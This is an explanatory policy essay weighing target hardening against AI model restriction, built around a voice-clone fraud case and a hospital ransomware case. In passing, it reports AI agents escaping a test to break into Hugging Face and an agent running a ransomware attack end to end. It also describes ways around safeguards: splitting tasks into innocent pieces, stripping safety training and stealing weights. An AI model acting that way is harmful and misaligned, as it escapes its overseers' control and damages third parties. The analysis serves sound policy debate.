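# Should AI-enabled harms be contained by hardening targets or by restricting AI models?

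## Where an AI-enabled attack can be stopped

Criminals and hostile states could already find weaknesses in software, write persuasive messages and imitate a person's voice, but this took skilled people and a lot of time. Artificial intelligence (AI) models can now do these things, which has made cyberattacks and fraud cheaper to carry out at scale. The two broad ways to contain the harm are hardening and model restriction. Hardening means making a target harder to attack or quicker to recover, for example by patching software or delaying suspicious payments. Most of this work falls to target operators, the organisations that run the systems under attack, such as banks, hospitals and website owners. Model restriction means any measure that limits what an AI model will do, or who can use it for what. AI providers, the companies that develop AI models or offer access to them, do most of this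 work.

The choice became urgent in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company's previous public model had found about 500 unknown flaws in open-source software. Mythos Preview also took little expertise to use. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point* repeats Anthropic's account that engineers without security training asked the model to find a way into a system overnight and had a working one by morning.

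Anthropic gave Mythos to a group of large technology companies and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The US government went further for a time. It barred access to Mythos and blocked the release of OpenAI's latest model, then lifted both restrictions at the end of June, Lawfare reported. That same month, the heads of the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cyber security agencies told business leaders to expect attack and defence to be transformed: "The timeline is not years, it is months" (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026). In late August, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft and dozens of others said in an open letter that there was a "limited window" for strengthening defences (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*).

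Much of the argument since then has centred on the word resilience. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists who favour hardening, define it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, divide it into resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting afterwards. A second login check helps a network resist a cyberattack, cutting off the infected part helps it absorb one, and restoring files from an offline backup helps it recover. Because recovery counts, if the same attacker gets into two hospitals, the one that is back at work in a day is more resilient than the one that needs a month. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) uses the word more narrowly, for the capacity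 to adapt, and contrasts adaptation with interventions that modify what AI can do. Bengio and colleagues also found little evidence on how well resilience measures work against AI in particular.

### A cloned voice and £8,000

The first of two invented cases is a fraud. A scammer takes a recording of a young man from a social platform and clones his voice with an AI tool. The scammer then phones the young man's grandmother, who lives alone, and uses the cloned voice to pose as him, saying he has crashed a car abroad, needs £8,000 today and doesn't want his parents to know. She sends the money through her banking app to the account of a "money mule", who lets criminals use it for a fee. The scammer moves the money on within the hour.

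This is an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a fraud in which the victim is deceived into sending the money themselves. Six parties had a chance to stop it, in roughly this order:

| Party | What it can see | What it could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI provider | The recording, the script and the customer's account | Ask for proof that the speaker consents; refuse the script; close the account |
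| Social platform | The young man's posts and the accounts that view or copy them | Offer tighter privacy settings; remove fake accounts |
| Phone network | The calling number and the length of the call, but not the conversation | Block or label the call; alert the bank |
| Pensioner | The whole story, but not the fact that the voice is false | Hang up and ring her grandson on his usual number |
| Sending bank (the target operator) | The amount, the new payee and her normal habits | Question, delay or refuse the payment |
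| Receiving bank | Money arriving in the mule's account and leaving at once | Freeze the account; return what is left |

No software maker appears here, because the scammer has not exploited a flaw in any software.

The AI provider comes first in the chain and knows the least about the harm. A request for a script in which a young man begs for money could be for a radio play. The provider may see nothing if the scammer uses an open-weight model, whose published trained parameters let anyone run or alter it without the developer's supervision. The pensioner knows far more, but it is hard for her to use that knowledge. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time.

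The sending bank can see an unusual payment and the phone network can see an unusual call, but neither proves much alone, so it helps to combine them. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) describes a scheme in which mobile networks send banks live signals of a possible scam. It also describes branch staff calling the police when a customer seems to be under a criminal's influence, which led to 12,034 emergency calls in 2025 and saved customers £58.8 million. In one case, a couple who had already paid a roofing firm £16,000 came back to the branch for another £15,000 while the roofers waited outside in their van. Our pensioner never visits a branch, so her bank has to act inside the app, in the minute or so before she sends the payment.

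UK Finance represents the banks, the only sector in Britain that has to reimburse victims, and wants technology and telecoms companies to carry more of the burden. It reports that 66% of APP fraud cases start online and another 17% through telecoms. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* puts the online share of losses at a little over 30%, so the platforms' role looks much smaller if the aim is to reduce losses rather than the number of victims.

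Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reported that APP losses grew by 22% in the first half of 2026, to £316 million, while losses from unauthorised payments fell by 2%. How much of that growth comes from AI is unknown. The FBI attributed $893 million of reported American losses in 2025 to scams involving AI. People over 60 or so are a natural target, and AARP, the American organisation for older people, puts older adults' share at $352 million. But calls that imitate a relative in distress accounted for only a little over $5 million, according to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025*. The pensioner's case is useful because it involves so many parties, but it is not typical of losses from AI-enabled fraud. The true figure for such calls is probably higher, since victims of fraud often fail to report it.

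### A flaw in web software and a small hospital

In the second case, an attacker picks a program that thousands of organisations use to run their websites and has an AI model examine its code. The model finds an unreported flaw and helps write a working exploit, code that uses the flaw to break in. The attacker breaks into several large companies. A security firm investigating one of the break-ins works out what happened and tells the software maker, which publishes a fix.

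A small hospital uses the same program for its appointments page. Nine days later, its only IT technician has not yet installed the fix. The attacker gets in through the page, reaches the patient records, copies them and locks the staff out. The hospital cancels operations and works on paper for two weeks while the technician restores the files from a backup.

| Party | What it can see | What it could do |
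| --- | --- | --- |
| AI provider | Requests to examine code and demonstrate a flaw; the customer's history | Refuse; ask who the customer is; suspend the account |
| Software maker | Its own code and the reports it receives | Find the flaw first; publish a fix fast; make updates install automatically |
| Security firms and government agencies | Similar break-ins at several organisations | Warn others; help those without staff of their own |
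| Hospital (the target operator) | Its own network and unusual activity on it | Install the fix; keep the website apart from the records; keep offline backups |
| Banks | A ransom payment, if the hospital makes one | Question or delay it |
| Patients | Nothing, until the hospital tells them | Almost nothing |

Phone networks and social platforms have no part in this version, though they would if the attacker had tricked an employee into giving up a password.

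An AI provider has more evidence to work with here than in the pensioner's case, because a customer who probes code for hours leaves a longer record than one who submits a single script. Bengio and colleagues describe providers that block the accounts of known attackers and run classifiers, automatic filters trained to recognise patterns such as a request for malicious software. They also describe experimental malware that contacts an AI service while it runs. The provider can disable this malware by suspending the attacker's account. These measures work only if the attacker uses the provider's own service, and an attacker with a capable open-weight model can work entirely offline.

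Among defenders, the software maker has the most leverage, because a single fix can protect every organisation that installs it. Anthropic therefore offered Mythos Preview first to companies and foundations that maintain software others depend on. But a fix doesn't protect the hospital until the technician applies it. Kapoor and Narayanan list hospitals among the places that are under-defended today, along with schools, power grids and small government agencies. The August letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, asks governments to give hospitals access to defensive AI and hands-on support, and asks AI companies to provide funding and training. Where operators cannot patch a system without interrupting an essential service, the signatories want them to put another safeguard around the weak point and check that it works.

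The hospital could have avoided most of the harm even after the attacker got in. The Five Eyes agencies tell organisations to assume that breaches will occur and to focus on containing them and recovering quickly. If the website had had no route to the patient records, the hospital would have lost only its appointments page for an afternoon. The backup limited a possibly permanent loss to two bad weeks, but it could not help with the copied records, which the attacker still has. This kind of hardening works whether the attacker used a restricted model, an open-weight one or no AI at all.

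### Why repair and attack need much the same skill

A capability is dual-use when it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Voice cloning is dual-use because an audiobook publisher and the scammer targeting the pensioner ask the tool for similar things. The overlap is greater with software flaws, because repairing a flaw and exploiting it take almost the same steps.

A researcher who wants to protect the hospital's web software reads the code for places where the programmer assumed something that an outsider could make untrue, then works out whether an outsider could reach them. Many suspected flaws turn out to be unreachable, or to matter only in some rare configuration, so the researcher tries to trigger the fault on a test machine. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, says in the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти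 у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) that it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. After writing the repair, the researcher runs the test attack again to check whether it still works. An attacker needs to do all of this except the repair.

An AI provider that reads a request often can't tell whether it comes from a defender or an attacker. *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* quotes Anthropic's acknowledgment, when it launched later models, that "the same queries" that help security professionals could be dangerous in the hands of malicious actors. There is also no obvious way to build a model without the ability to answer such queries. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's abilities to its general strength in coding and reasoning, which ordinary programmers also pay for.

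Attackers' and defenders' work doesn't overlap completely. Axios noted that earlier models could find flaws and that Mythos Preview could also write the exploits, so a model can have the first ability without the second, at least for a while. A provider could try to allow flaw-finding and block exploit-writing, but honest researchers would then lose a step that Anley considers essential. Defenders also have to make sure that a repair breaks nothing else and reaches every machine, while an attacker needs only one unrepaired machine.

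Providers have responded by considering who is asking as well as what they ask. Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes in which security professionals prove their identity and get fewer refusals. Anthropic divided its programme into three tiers of access in October 2026. But researchers told InternetUA that a verified user may still get a full answer one day and a refusal to the same request on another, and some teams have moved to open-weight models on their own machines.

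### Three positions and the facts that divide them

Advocates of hardening expect attackers to get capable models whatever AI providers do, so they would put money and attention into protecting the targets. Kapoor and Narayanan add that restriction burdens companies for what other people do with their tools and relies on a single chokepoint that one technical breakthrough could remove.

Advocates of restriction point to the damage that a single attack on critical infrastructure could do, and to the fact that nobody can reliably prevent such attacks today. They conclude that the only safe course is to keep the most dangerous models out of general circulation, according to *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, in which the policy researcher Helen Toner summarizes their view and then disagrees with it.

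Toner favors delaying wide access for a limited time, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", and using that time to harden targets. She thinks indefinite restriction would fail because the cost of reproducing a capability drops quickly once someone has achieved it.

These disagreements are partly about liberty and who deserves the burden, but they also depend a good deal on facts, such as how long a restriction holds. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. Toner writes that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip within only a couple of years. The two estimates measure different things, and the shorter one matters more for the hospital because its attacker can rent a large computer instead of waiting until a gaming chip is enough.

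The value of any delay gained by restricting AI models depends on how quickly the operators of targeted systems can use it to strengthen their defenses. Anthropic expects that defending the world's software might take years, while AI capabilities advance substantially within months. Restriction could also slow the defenders down. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that a focus on access to AI models may draw money and political attention away from upgrading infrastructure.

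People also disagree about who gains more when everyone has the same model. Joshua Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders do, since they outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check software before they release it. He adds that AI has been able to help with deception for several years without transforming what attackers do. Fraud figures cast some doubt on that last claim. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection, says in its contribution to UK Finance's report that scam attempts at nine British financial institutions rose by 62% in 2025, though it does not isolate the effect of AI. Kapoor and Narayanan, who share much of Saxe's outlook, accept that attackers can skip the slow process that organisations such as hospitals go through to adopt new tools.

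The remaining question is which party prevents harm when it has to pay for the loss. Economists look for the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply, and there were six candidates in the case of the pensioner who lost £8,000 to a scammer. But a bank or phone company that could stop a payment cheaply may not do so if someone else bears the loss.

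## The case for hardening targets

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the fullest argument for hardening. They first made it in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, and have since revised parts of it. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change society as electricity and the internet did, over decades and under human control. In a second essay for the institute, in May 2026, they explained that their view of misuse depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, rather than on how slowly AI changes society.

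### Why Narayanan and Kapoor look beyond the model

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the fact that a model often lacks the information to tell whether its output will do harm. In their example, a criminal uses AI to trick a company's employees into giving up their passwords. The model goes through social media profiles, picks out people who have shared personal details and writes each of them a persuasive email. A marketing firm might ask for much the same work. The criminal turns these steps into an attack by combining them, and only the criminal's own software contains the plan for doing so.

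They conclude that strict controls inside a model will block the marketing firm, while loose ones will help any criminal who breaks the job into innocent-looking pieces. A provider could give the model more information about each user, such as a search history, to help it judge intentions. But a basic rule of security is to give every program only the access it needs, and a model with access to everyone's search history creates a new way for that data to leak. They accept that training models to refuse harmful requests deters casual attackers.

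This kind of trick, called phishing, supports their argument better than the hospital attack would, because an attacker who spends hours probing code gives the AI provider more to judge by.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that governments can keep capable models in a few hands, a policy they call nonproliferation. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, since many developers have published their methods, a government can easily afford to train a leading model, and the cost keeps falling. They argue that a state would therefore have to keep extending its restrictions to make them last, from export controls on chips to licences for new models and limits on open-weight ones. They ask supporters of restriction to say where they would stop. Some governments may already doubt that restriction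 can work. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads the Five Eyes warning of June 2026 as an admission that nobody can now keep powerful offensive AI from malicious actors.

Finally, the argument draws on the history of tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. A fuzzer, for example, feeds a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs to see which ones make it fail. Anyone, including attackers, could download these tools, yet they became a standard part of defence because software makers had better access to their own systems and used the tools more effectively. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that such changes can be painful, noting that in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

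The comparison with fuzzers is incomplete because newer models such as Mythos Preview can write exploits as well as find faults. A fuzzer only finds the fault. A person then has to write the exploit, and few people had the skill to do so, which limited how many attackers could benefit from a free fuzzer.

### The objection to extraordinary intervention

The May 2026 essay was a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify "extraordinary" government action, including bans on the sale of some products. Kapoor and Narayanan treat "extraordinary" as a matter of degree. They consider three features, and think the more of them a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs.

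Proponents of hardening targets raise three objections to restricting AI models. First, restrictions act on anticipated harms instead of demonstrated ones. Proponents don't rule out precaution, but they object to it more strongly when a less restrictive alternative exists, as they believe it does here. Second, restrictions burden people who aren't responsible for the harm. A ban on releasing a model affects the company that built it and all its honest users in order to stop a few criminals. Third, restrictions bypass the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration, and so escape the democratic checks meant to protect people's liberty.

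Advocates of hardening targets cite encryption as a warning against restricting AI models. The American government feared that criminals would use encryption to hide from the police, so it imposed export controls, proposed compulsory backdoors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and government decisions eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online shopping and banking. If the restrictions had lasted, banks would have had a much harder time protecting their customers' accounts.

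The objection about anticipated harms is somewhat weaker than it was in May. Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions* describes a case from July 2026 in which, according to the security firm Sysdig, an AI agent carried out a ransomware attack from start to finish. When its exploit did not fit the target, the agent rewrote the code in 31 seconds without human direction. By September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) had written in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity, that AI might plausibly upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that this called for urgent action.

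They do accept some restrictions. In the May essay, they place voluntary pre-release tests low on their scale and say such tests could give defenders more time to prepare. Toner also wants restrictions to buy defenders time, though she would go further than they would.

### What they would do, and why governments haven't

Kapoor and Narayanan want experts to use AI to stage friendly attacks on schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, to find their weaknesses before criminals do. They would also extend bug bounties, which technology companies pay to people who report flaws, to products outside the technology industry. The 2025 essay adds early-warning systems, mandatory reporting of serious incidents, legal protection for researchers, and incentives for software makers to use AI in defence.

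Most of these policies would be worth having even if the two authors are wrong about AI's future. They acknowledge that releasing open models and making AI widely available to defenders might be exceptions, because these would help if AI remained a tool but make things worse if it became a superintelligence that people struggled to control. They recommend both "cautiously" and want governments to be ready to change course.

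Kapoor and Narayanan blame the way government works, especially in the United States, for how little hardening governments have done. Congress has to pass laws and provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and someone has to get help to thousands of separate organisations. Many people can block or delay the work. A restriction on AI companies needs only a decision by the president's administration. They concede that a restriction is also morally satisfying, because it burdens the companies that create the risk.

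Bengio and colleagues add an economic reason. When a hospital separates its website from its patient records, some of the benefit goes to patients, insurers and neighbouring hospitals, so the hospital has too little reason to spend the money. AI developers bear only some of the cost of the risks they create. Little money has gone to resilience. The UK's AI Security Institute offered grants totalling up to £4 million, and Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint fund of $2 million, while private investment in generative AI came to $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but resilience is only one of the causes that will share it.

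This explanation complicates the case for hardening, because if governments are too slow and divided to harden targets, one that gives up restriction may end up with neither safeguard. Kapoor and Narayanan recognize this risk and predict that governments that fail to invest in resilience will be forced into restrictions that cost more and work less well.

### The view from security work

Saxe reaches a similar conclusion from the daily experience of defending networks. He writes that a skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organisation it chooses, as companies that have paid for penetration tests, in which hired experts stage a break-in, can confirm. Better models therefore add less than people assume to what the most capable attackers can do. Defenders are losing, so they have a strong reason to adopt AI quickly.

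Saxe also doubts that serious attackers will rely on closed models, where a provider's staff can monitor them and cut off their access. They can instead take an open-weight model, remove its safety training and train it further on attack techniques. Restricting closed models would then mostly keep them from defenders, so Saxe would release them widely and keep the monitoring.

He lists six ordinary problems to fix: administrators' login pages open to the whole internet, accounts without a second login check, software with known flaws, users with more access than they need, networks with no internal barriers, and broken activity logs. Fixing them requires no new discoveries, and an organisation that fixed all six would be harder to attack, whether or not the attacker used AI.

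The same list can be used against him, because security experts have recommended most of these fixes for many years and organisations still haven't made them. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, expects AI-enabled attacks to exploit this backlog. IAPS also points out that computing power helps attackers train better models and get more out of a model on a difficult task. Saxe's claim that defenders have more of it may well be true in total, but the hospital with one technician has almost none. Aspen Digital agrees that defenders have more people, more computing power and better access to their own systems, but warns that none of this will "convert automatically" into protection. An organisation can't benefit from computing power unless its staff know what to run on it.

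Saxe's point about skilled attackers also leaves out unskilled ones. An elite team could always have broken into a small hospital, but it had more valuable targets. If AI lets a mediocre criminal do the same work with little effort, the hospital becomes worth attacking.

### The argument from law and economics

The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can’t Export-Control the Future* argues that AI is more like malware than uranium because it is hard to contain and easy to adapt. It recommends modeling AI policy on cybersecurity and fraud prevention, where defenders watch for abuse and limit the damage but don't expect to keep the means of attack out of circulation.

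In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, a post on the center's blog, Stout (2026) also argues that a ban on open-weight models would remove the cheapest defence along with the threat. Billions of devices need protection, and most of their owners won't pay $200 a month for a leading model. A free open-weight model can run on the device itself, where it can check messages for phishing or look through activity logs. Stout says this is partly why DARPA, the American military's research agency, released the systems from its AI security competition as open source.

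Stout, whose slogan is "Secure the door before banning the key," also expects restriction to weaken the incentive of the companies it favours to protect their own services. If a government bans a leading AI company's open-weight rivals, the company no longer risks losing customers to them when it leaves its service badly protected. The public bears much of the loss if criminals abuse that service. Economists call this moral hazard, taking less care because someone else bears the loss.

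But the first targets he wants to harden are AI companies. He thinks that firms which provide access to models may be the least-cost avoiders, because they can see how customers open accounts, pay and use the service long before a regulator could. His main example is distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of an AI company's model, making that company both provider and victim. The reasoning applies less well to the pensioner's case, where the AI provider saw only a recording and a script.

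Stout and Saxe both want AI providers to monitor their customers and stop abuse, which is a form of model restriction. But they oppose withholding capable models from the public.

### Does a fixed flaw stay fixed?

A clear advantage of hardening is that it works whatever tools an attacker uses. Once the software maker has fixed the flaw in the hospital's web software and the technician has installed the fix, no one can use that flaw to get in, whether they have Mythos Preview, an open-weight model or no AI at all. By contrast, when an AI provider refuses a request, it stops only people who use that provider's model, and only until another model can do the job.

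How much a repair helps depends on how many flaws remain. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an attacker's model finds ten at random. The attacker will have nine usable flaws on average if defenders have repaired ten at random, and one if they have repaired ninety. Even one may be enough to get in, so most of the benefit comes only when defenders have repaired nearly all the flaws.

AI might make that possible. *Vulnerabilities and exploits where are we headed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that models are starting to search code thoroughly enough to leave attackers with very few unknown flaws, especially if developers run the search before they release a program. The post leaves open whether each new generation of models will find more elaborate flaws that the previous one missed.

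*Cybersecurity after Mythos* describes Anthropic's early results as somewhat encouraging. If flaws were endless, a model as strong as Mythos Preview should have found about a thousand 27-year-old bugs in OpenBSD. It found one, along with several hundred flaws in the Firefox browser, roughly as expected if each flaw is a little harder to find than the last. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one model at one time, and OpenBSD's developers are unusually careful. The Idaho National Laboratory, an American government research centre, is more pessimistic. It describes trying to stay ahead of attackers through superior skill as a treadmill that AI has sped up, and thinks the approach may be near its limit.

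Offline backups and barriers inside a network avoid this problem, because they don't depend on finding flaws.

Defences against fraud have no close equivalent to repairing a flaw. The pensioner's bank can delay an unusual payment whether the voice on the phone is an AI clone or a human imitation. But the scammer can coach her to tell the bank that the money is for a new kitchen, or target customers of a bank with weaker checks. Moving from a protected target to an unprotected one is called displacement. Because of it, the best-protected bank's figures may overstate the fall in total harm.

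### Weak evidence, missing defences and the bill

Bengio and colleagues call current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested". Plans for responding to a cyberattack are fairly mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage. The measures Bengio and colleagues list come from experience with threats that didn't involve AI, and their value varies with a country's language, wealth and institutions. An organisation's preparations can also fail because of weaknesses in other organisations it depends on. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were delayed because damaged roads and railways kept airline staff from getting to work.

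Narayanan and Kapoor expect email filters, browser protections and similar defences, developed over decades against human attackers, to keep working against AI with some strengthening. This is convincing for backups, which restore the same files regardless of who destroyed the originals, but less so for defences that rely on the attacker being slow, such as a technician who reads the security alerts each morning.

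Some harms are also hard to defend against. *Small models, big threats* (2026) warns, for example, that it may be much easier to design and release a biological weapon with AI's help than to make a vaccine and get it to a whole population. Bengio and colleagues cite a study which found that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that society can act before it needs the vaccine. An attacker must first obtain materials, use specialised equipment and acquire practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Governments can intervene at those points, for example by having companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. This is a good reply, but it relies on a kind of measure they are wary of elsewhere. Screening burdens DNA companies and honest laboratories to stop a few criminals, and it works because would-be attackers have to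 buy from a small number of suppliers.

Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but somebody has to pay for it, and the places they describe as under-defended are mostly the ones with the least money. They want public investment to fill the gap and argue that it would still cost far less than enforcing a strict ban on proliferation. Aspen Digital proposes that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, give operators of critical infrastructure a catalogue of AI tools, training and worked examples. The training matters because using a model can turn up thousands of possible flaws, most of them unimportant, at a hospital that has nobody to sort them.

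*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, supports preparation of this kind but says it must "reinforce, not replace" efforts to govern AI at its source. Advocates of hardening have moved some way towards that view. In September, after OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do. That would make a company pay when its own agent attacks a hospital, but it doesn't settle who should pay when a criminal uses the company's model to do so. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, called for a broad range of defences, with resilience at the centre because it is the most neglected. They still expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

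## The case for restricting AI models

Kapoor and Narayanan expect capable models to remain widely available. Supporters of restriction reply that availability depends a good deal on what a few companies release and to whom. An AI provider can also change what its model does for every customer in an evening, whereas the small hospital in the earlier example hadn't installed an existing fix after nine days.

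### The kinds of restriction

Developers build the most basic restriction into the model itself. In refusal training, they reward the model for declining harmful requests until it also declines similar ones it hasn't seen before. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also describes "circuit breakers", which interrupt a model when its internal activity shows that it is working on a topic such as weapon-making.

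A filter is a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests and answers while people use the main model. Anthropic added several to Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public in June 2026. Anthropic says that when a filter flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model answers instead and the customer gets a notice.

An AI company has to choose how cautious to make each filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) compares a request to build a chain of exploits, which is clearly dangerous, with a request to look for flaws in code, which is ambiguous. Fable 5's filters block both, along with a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. A wider margin stops more attackers but also turns away more honest customers.

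Monitoring covers a customer's behaviour over a longer period. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from businesses, so that its staff can spot an attack spread over many requests and close the account. Identity checks make it harder for a banned customer to sign up again under another name. They also let a provider relax its filters for people with a good reason to ask. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a virologist who proves her identity and gets answers that a new anonymous account would not get.

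All these measures fail if someone steals the model's weights, the trained parameters that determine what it can do. A thief can run the model without filters or monitoring and train it to stop refusing harmful requests. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want companies to limit which employees can reach the weights and to screen staff more carefully. They don't think a company can keep out a superpower's best spies without years of effort and the loss of many foreign researchers. They aim instead to stop terrorists, as well as employees who believe everyone should have the weights.

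A company can also delay a model's release or give it only to chosen partners. Governments can test models before release, ask for a delay or order a company to withdraw one. They can also control the chips needed to train and run models. Hendrycks and colleagues propose licences for sales of advanced chips, inspections of data centres, and chips that report their location and shut down if smuggled abroad.

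People can sometimes evade these safeguards, and Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend using several safeguards together, so that one catches some of what another misses.

### Why act at the source?

A provider can restrict its AI models quickly. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a government order that led it to disable its two newest models. By the next day it had disabled them for every customer, and nobody had to install anything. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on July 1 with an improved filter, the change also covered every user at once.

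Repairs to targets spread much more slowly. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that some critical infrastructure runs for years or decades with known flaws. The operator may be unable to interrupt the service, the software's maker may have gone out of business, or other equipment may work only with the old version. They accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is in a better position.

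Providers can also see misuse that no single victim can. The attacker in the hospital case broke into several large companies first, and each company saw only its own break-in. If the attacker used one account with one AI provider, the provider had a record of the work behind all the break-ins and could have closed the account before the attack on the hospital. The same is true, to a lesser extent, in the case of the pensioner who lost £8,000. A provider can learn little from a single recording of a young man's voice, but it can much more easily judge an account that clones 40 strangers' voices in a week, each with a script about a car crash. The provider has no such record if the attacker uses an open-weight model.

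The case for restriction is strongest for attacks that need to succeed only once. A bank can refund a defrauded pensioner, and a hospital can restore its files, but an engineered virus could keep spreading after its release. Hendrycks and colleagues also write that an attacker who switched huge numbers of digital thermostats on and off together could cause power grid surges that burn out transformers, some of which take years to replace.

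Reducing the number of people able to attempt such attacks makes a success less likely. Suppose defences stop 99% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. If 100 groups try, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If restrictions leave only ten groups able to try, the chance falls to about 10% with the same defences. A restriction can therefore be valuable without stopping everyone, but it has to stop people who would otherwise have been capable of the attack, and it is hard to know how many of them there are.

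Some people would try to cause mass casualties. In 1995, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the cult's expertise as limited and fear that a similar group could do far more damage with step-by-step help from AI.

### The nonproliferation argument

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, would limit technologies that favour attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They would widely spread technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and they leave room for debate about those that favour attackers but cause only local harm. Fraud with cloned voices is hard to classify, because each theft is local but scammers can repeat it thousands of times.

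Hendrycks and colleagues compare advanced AI chips to enriched uranium. Few companies can make the chips, and inspectors can count them. The computing power used to train a model also predicts its abilities well, with a correlation of more than 95% with scores on standard tests. Kapoor and Narayanan object that any government can afford to train a leading model, but this objection is weaker here because Hendrycks and colleagues mainly want to stop terrorists and small pariah states. Chip controls do little, however, to restrict models whose weights are already public.

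Hendrycks and colleagues expect self-interest to lead rival powers to cooperate on restricting AI models. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons because neither country wanted terrorists to get them. Governments could similarly agree to ban publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist, since no government can recall weights once they are public.

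They are wary of some stronger measures. They think a voluntary halt to AI development would fail because armed forces want the dangerous capabilities and no country could check that its rivals had stopped. They also doubt that traditional licensing would suit AI, since the best safeguards change every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They prefer mandatory government testing of safeguards, with some liability for developers whose models help cause serious harm.

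Some proponents of restricting AI models acknowledge that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution". It gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment, so even this case for restriction partly depends on hardening.

### Dangers that nobody planned

The journalist Derek Thompson, whose call for "extraordinary" government action Kapoor and Narayanan answered in May, has a different reason for going beyond ordinary policy. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026), he calls their essay on AI as normal technology one of the wisest things he has read about AI, then asks what happens if it is wrong. He worries that a model might build a better model, which would then build a better one again. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of reaching that point by 2028 at 60%. Thompson contrasts this with cars, which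 changed the world but did not turn themselves into more advanced machines.

Governments usually learn about a product's dangers over many years, as they did with cars. If a new danger can appear between one AI model and the next, they may have to act before anyone has been hurt. This answers the objection that restrictions target harms that haven't happened yet, but only if dangers do appear that suddenly.

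Smaller jumps in capability already do this, without any self-improvement. Anthropic tested Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 for vetted users, on a step in designing viruses that deliver gene therapies. The model had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Anthropic hadn't trained it for this task, yet it beat models built for work on proteins. Shell assembly is the easiest trait of such a virus to predict, and predicting it well is far from building a weapon. But the result helps explain why Anthropic stopped relying on filters that covered only a narrow set of questions about bioweapons.

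In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) expect biology to be harder to handle than software. A few weeks with Mythos may be enough for a software company to find and repair its worst flaws, but vaccines and stockpiles take much longer to prepare. They conclude that governments should start preparing now, because reviewing models before release won't provide enough time.

### What companies and the US government did in 2026

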